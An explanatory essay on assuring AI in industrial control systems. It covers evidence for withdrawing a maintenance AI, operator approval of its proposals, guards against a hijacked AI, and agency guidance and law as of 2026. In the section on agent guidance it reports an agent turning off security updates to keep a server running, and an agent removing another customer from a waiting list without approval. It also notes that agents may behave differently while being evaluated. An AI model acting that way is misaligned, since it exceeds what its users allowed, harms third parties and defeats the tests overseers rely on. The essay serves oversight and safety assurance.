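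The company should choose its conditions for withdrawing the AI before it starts, because people who have paid for a system are reluctant to give it up. Some conditions are simple, and the company should retest the AI whenever there is a new type of sensor or a new version of the model. A condition based on performance has to balance wrongful withdrawals against unnoticed deterioration. Suppose the company withdraws the AI if it misses three or more of ten failures. An AI that still catches 80% of failures has a 32% chance of being withdrawn through bad luck, and one that has deteriorated and catches only 50% has a 95% chance of being withdrawn. If the company waits for five misses, those chances fall to 3% and 62%. At this level, a deteriorated AI causes some extra downtime, so the looser rule may be good enough.

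### Permission to change the settings

Now suppose the AI may also propose changes, such as running a generator at lower power when a bearing looks worn, and an operator must approve each one. The claim must then be stronger: no approved change will take the generator outside its safe limits.

The company therefore needs evidence about its operators. If the AI proposes ten changes a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous proposal appears about every 100 days. If operators reject 90% of these, one gets through about every three years. To show with 95% confidence that operators reject at least 90%, the company would have to plant about 30 dangerous proposals among the real ones and see the operators reject them all. At one a month, this takes two and a half years. The company could plant them more often, but operators who expect traps are more careful than usual.

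The operators also need a way to check the AI's proposals independently. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare an AI's output with other sensors or with what they can see and hear themselves, since a worn bearing may be audible. The company must show that the command that reaches the generator is the one the operator approved. Its logs should record the AI under a separate identity, so that an investigator can tell the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. If the operator has only the AI's explanation to rely on, or only a few seconds to decide, the approval adds little safety, and the company should refuse this level.

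At the third level the AI changes the settings by itself. Bad commands can wreck a generator within minutes, as researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007. They took over a protective relay, a device meant to keep a generator safe, and used it to disconnect a large diesel generator from the grid and reconnect it out of step. Operators would have had little chance to step in. CISA and its partners warn that when AI is in direct control, problems can escalate before anyone is aware of them, and they advise owners to limit such control unless a person is in the loop.

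The case for direct control therefore has to rest on a guard and a fallback. The company would need to show that the guard has its own sensors, blocks dangerous commands even when an attacker controls the AI, and acts before the generator can be damaged. Withdrawal of the AI must also be automatic. The company would need to show that the plant returns to ordinary automatic control when the AI fails, and to have tested this on the actual machine.

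| What the AI may do | Worst result of a bad answer | Further evidence needed | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise, from exported data | A wasted inspection, or a failure that the old alarms catch late | Comparison with a simpler method, a trial on the company's own generators | The simpler method does as well, or the data is too sensitive to export |
| Propose changes for approval | A damaged generator, if the operator agrees | Planted errors, independent readings, a protected path for commands | The operator has no time or no other source of information |
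| Change settings itself | A wrecked generator within minutes | A separate guard tested under attack, a tested fallback, automatic withdrawal | Nobody can define safe limits that a guard could enforce |

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging how critical the decision is, as well as the system. They ask how much harm a bad decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether it could be undone. A company can cancel a subscription to maintenance advice next month, but a wrecked generator may take many months to replace. Direct control also has to bring some benefit in return for the risk. Governors without AI have kept generators at the right speed for more than a century, so for many plants the third level would be hard to justify even if the AI worked perfectly.

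### What the agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider its use in the particular plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They are sensible but so general that few people would disagree with them.

In a table of risks, CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Their reason is that such models can invent plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, so the warning applies to a language model that decides when a generator should shut down, but not to one that summarises maintenance reports.

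The agencies also acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly fit office computing, that AI may not meet the safety certifications industry requires, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for industrial plants. An owner who follows all the advice may therefore still have no recognised standard for judging the result.

In May 2026, six agencies from five countries went further in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work and never to give them broad access. They too suggest looking for a simpler solution first, such as eliminating a repetitive, low-value task. If an organisation does use an agent, they recommend giving it more freedom in stages, with human approval at set points and a way to return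 to an earlier version.

Their examples show why. In one, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates, because updates require restarts. In another, an agent has access to a company's finances, e-mail and contracts. An intruder breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it, and the logs look normal because the agent was allowed to approve payments. That August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

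The agencies write in the May guidance that agents based on language models may behave differently while being evaluated. This is a serious problem for assurance cases, because a bad agent may then pass a test almost as often as a good one, and by the formula above, a pass would be very weak evidence that the agent is good. A company could test the agent under conditions that the agent cannot distinguish from real use, or rely on a guard that does not depend on how the agent behaves.

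The agencies are not entirely consistent. They restrict agents to low-risk tasks, but also recommend that several agents and a person approve any high-stakes action. They may expect some organisations to ignore the restriction, since they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

### A network that may already have an intruder

On 8 October 2026 the NSA published advice on applying zero trust to operational technology, mainly for military and other national-security systems. Zero trust assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network, so the system keeps checking users, devices and messages, as ExecutiveGov explains. Being inside the network is not enough to get access. If the generator company's AI asks for a temperature reading, the system checks that the AI is allowed to have it, and if the AI tries to change the generator's speed, the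 system refuses.

Zero trust fits Neumann's warning well because it does not assume that the surrounding network is trustworthy. It protects the first two levels of authority better than the third. An intruder who takes over an AI with permission to control the generator can send commands using the AI's genuine credentials. Zero trust can limit how far the intruder gets, but a guard still has to check whether each command is safe.

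The other difficulty is old equipment, which may not support the controls that office computers use, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. An earlier American guide, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), concludes that "blanket application" of office methods is neither reasonable nor feasible, as quoted by 24x7. An owner can put a gateway in front of an old controller to do the checking for it, but a gateway that fails or makes a mistake can block a command that the plant needs. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warns against letting software respond to attacks on its own, because it might cut off a military base's clean water.

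The newest American documents may call AI "super intelligence", because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to ExecutiveGov, the term covers the same technologies that federal law calls AI, so it would include a program that predicts worn bearings. NSA (2026) released advice that October on "SI control incidents", meaning cases in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend.

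### What is compulsory

None of this guidance is law. CISA and its partners state that everything done under the December document is voluntary, and the NSA's announcement of its zero-trust advice gave no deadline. As of December 2026, the binding rules cover narrower groups.

| Text | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI in operational technology, December 2025 | Nobody | Advice |
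| Guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Nobody | Advice |
| NSA guidance on zero trust, October 2026 | Nobody, on its own | Advice |
| Pentagon's zero-trust activities, November 2025 | Units of the department | 84 compulsory, 21 for later |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Mainly suppliers | Law, but not yet applicable |
| US law on the cybersecurity of medical devices | Makers who seek authorisation | In force since 2023 |
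| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | The department | Internal policy, issued in 2023 |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to turning Neumann's concerns into legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their lives. Suppliers must declare how accurate a system is and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings, which they can do with backups or fail-safe plans. They must also protect it against poisoned data, altered models and inputs designed to deceive it. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so a lot depends on technical standards and on what regulators accept as "appropriate".

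AI counts as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, water or gas, among other uses. A component is a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. So the program that only advises on maintenance is probably not high-risk, but one that controls the generator might well be. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

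These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, so the postponement also exempts more systems.

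American law on medical devices is narrower but already applies. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that seeks authorisation for a device with software that can connect to the Internet must plan how it will find and fix vulnerabilities. It must also supply updates, list the device's software components, and give reasonable assurance that "the device and related systems" are secure. Related systems include, for example, the server that delivers the updates. The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks this material.

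The FDA's guidance explains how a company can meet these duties, for example by modelling threats and testing the device as an attacker would. For AI, the agency also lets a company describe the changes it plans to make to a model, then make them without a new application as long as it tests them as promised. The guidance is not binding, but a company that does not follow it must persuade the agency that another method is as good.

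The law does not cover devices already in use unless their makers apply for authorisation of a changed version. It also does not cover the hospital's own network, so the tumour detector could meet every requirement and still receive a scan that somebody altered on the way.

The main US defence policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every shot. The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, which ordinary testing leaves out. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department can amend the directive without asking Congress,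 so a contractor should check for later changes before relying on the 2023 text.

The Pentagon also has binding rules on its control systems. Nexus' *Pentagon Mandates Zero Trust Security Framework for Operational Technology Environments* (2026) reports that a document of November 2025 sets 105 activities, of which 84 are compulsory. They apply to systems such as the department's power supplies and building controls. The security company Forescout points out that the internal systems of weapons are outside the document's scope for now and have separate guidance. The building controls on a base may therefore face clearer zero-trust requirements than its aircraft. Work on both continues. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported in December that defence leaders were trying to secure old hardware.

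### Can a small utility follow the advice?

The guidance on agents contains more than 70 recommended practices, 23 of them for deploying an agent. If each of those 23 took two days a year, together they would take about a fifth of one employee's time. That is manageable for a large power company but much harder for a waterworks with a single technician.

Small utilities appear to struggle to meet even the legal minimums. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements, such as assessing their risks and planning for emergencies. Some still used the passwords that came with their equipment, and a utility that has not changed those is unlikely to work through 23 recommendations about AI. The inspected systems were not a random sample, so the national rate of violations may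 be lower.

The agency has also had trouble making cybersecurity checks mandatory. In March 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

The criticism is weaker for a utility that gives AI little authority. Most of the recommendations concern what an agent may do, so they matter less for a program that only reads exported data and sends a weekly report. The cheapest way to comply is often to leave the AI disconnected from the pumps. Some first steps also cost almost nothing. Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT recommends holding hour-long exercises in which staff talk through an attack, and starting with the systems where an unauthorised change would cause immediate physical harm.

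A utility may acquire AI without choosing to. CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now have built-in AI, which may need an Internet connection. They advise owners to demand details of these features from suppliers, and the right to switch them off. A large utility can put this in a contract, but one with a single technician will probably have to accept the supplier's terms. This is a good reason to require manufacturers to secure their devices, as the medical-device law does. One manufacturer can secure a controller for thousands of utilities, and would do it better than each utility's technicians working separately.

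### What a delay costs

Other critics argue that strict requirements keep useful tools from people who would benefit. There is good evidence that some of these tools work. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read with or without AI. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. In a country that screens a million women a year, delaying AI by a year would mean missing about 1,400 cancers at screening. Not all of these would have killed anyone, and some would have been found in time anyway, but waiting still does harm. Waymo's crash figures support the same argument for driverless cars.

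Delay also has benefits, because testing keeps out harmful tools. Suppose that four out of five new medical programs would each save 100 lives a year, and the fifth would cause 300 deaths a year. A regulator who admits them all immediately saves an average of 20 lives a year per program. One who tests them for a year and then admits only the good ones saves nobody in the first year but an average of 80 a year after that. Once testing ends, it takes four months to make up for the lives not saved during the delay. If the bad program would cause only 50 deaths a year, admitting everything saves an average of 70 lives a year, and making up for the delay takes seven years. The result would also change if doctors soon noticed the bad program and stopped using it.

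As described earlier, many recalls of AI devices came soon after authorisation, which suggests that American rules for medical AI do not cause much unnecessary delay. The program in the Swedish trial was already on sale when the trial began.

Some requirements delay a product much more than others. A trial that counts cancers can take years because the cancers have to appear. For a new product, encrypting the link between a scanner and an archive, or signing the scans, takes much less time and requires no patients. Good figures for how long the security requirements alone delay a product are hard to find. But the Swedish results give no reason to omit these requirements, since the trial measured how well the AI worked when nobody was tampering with the scans.
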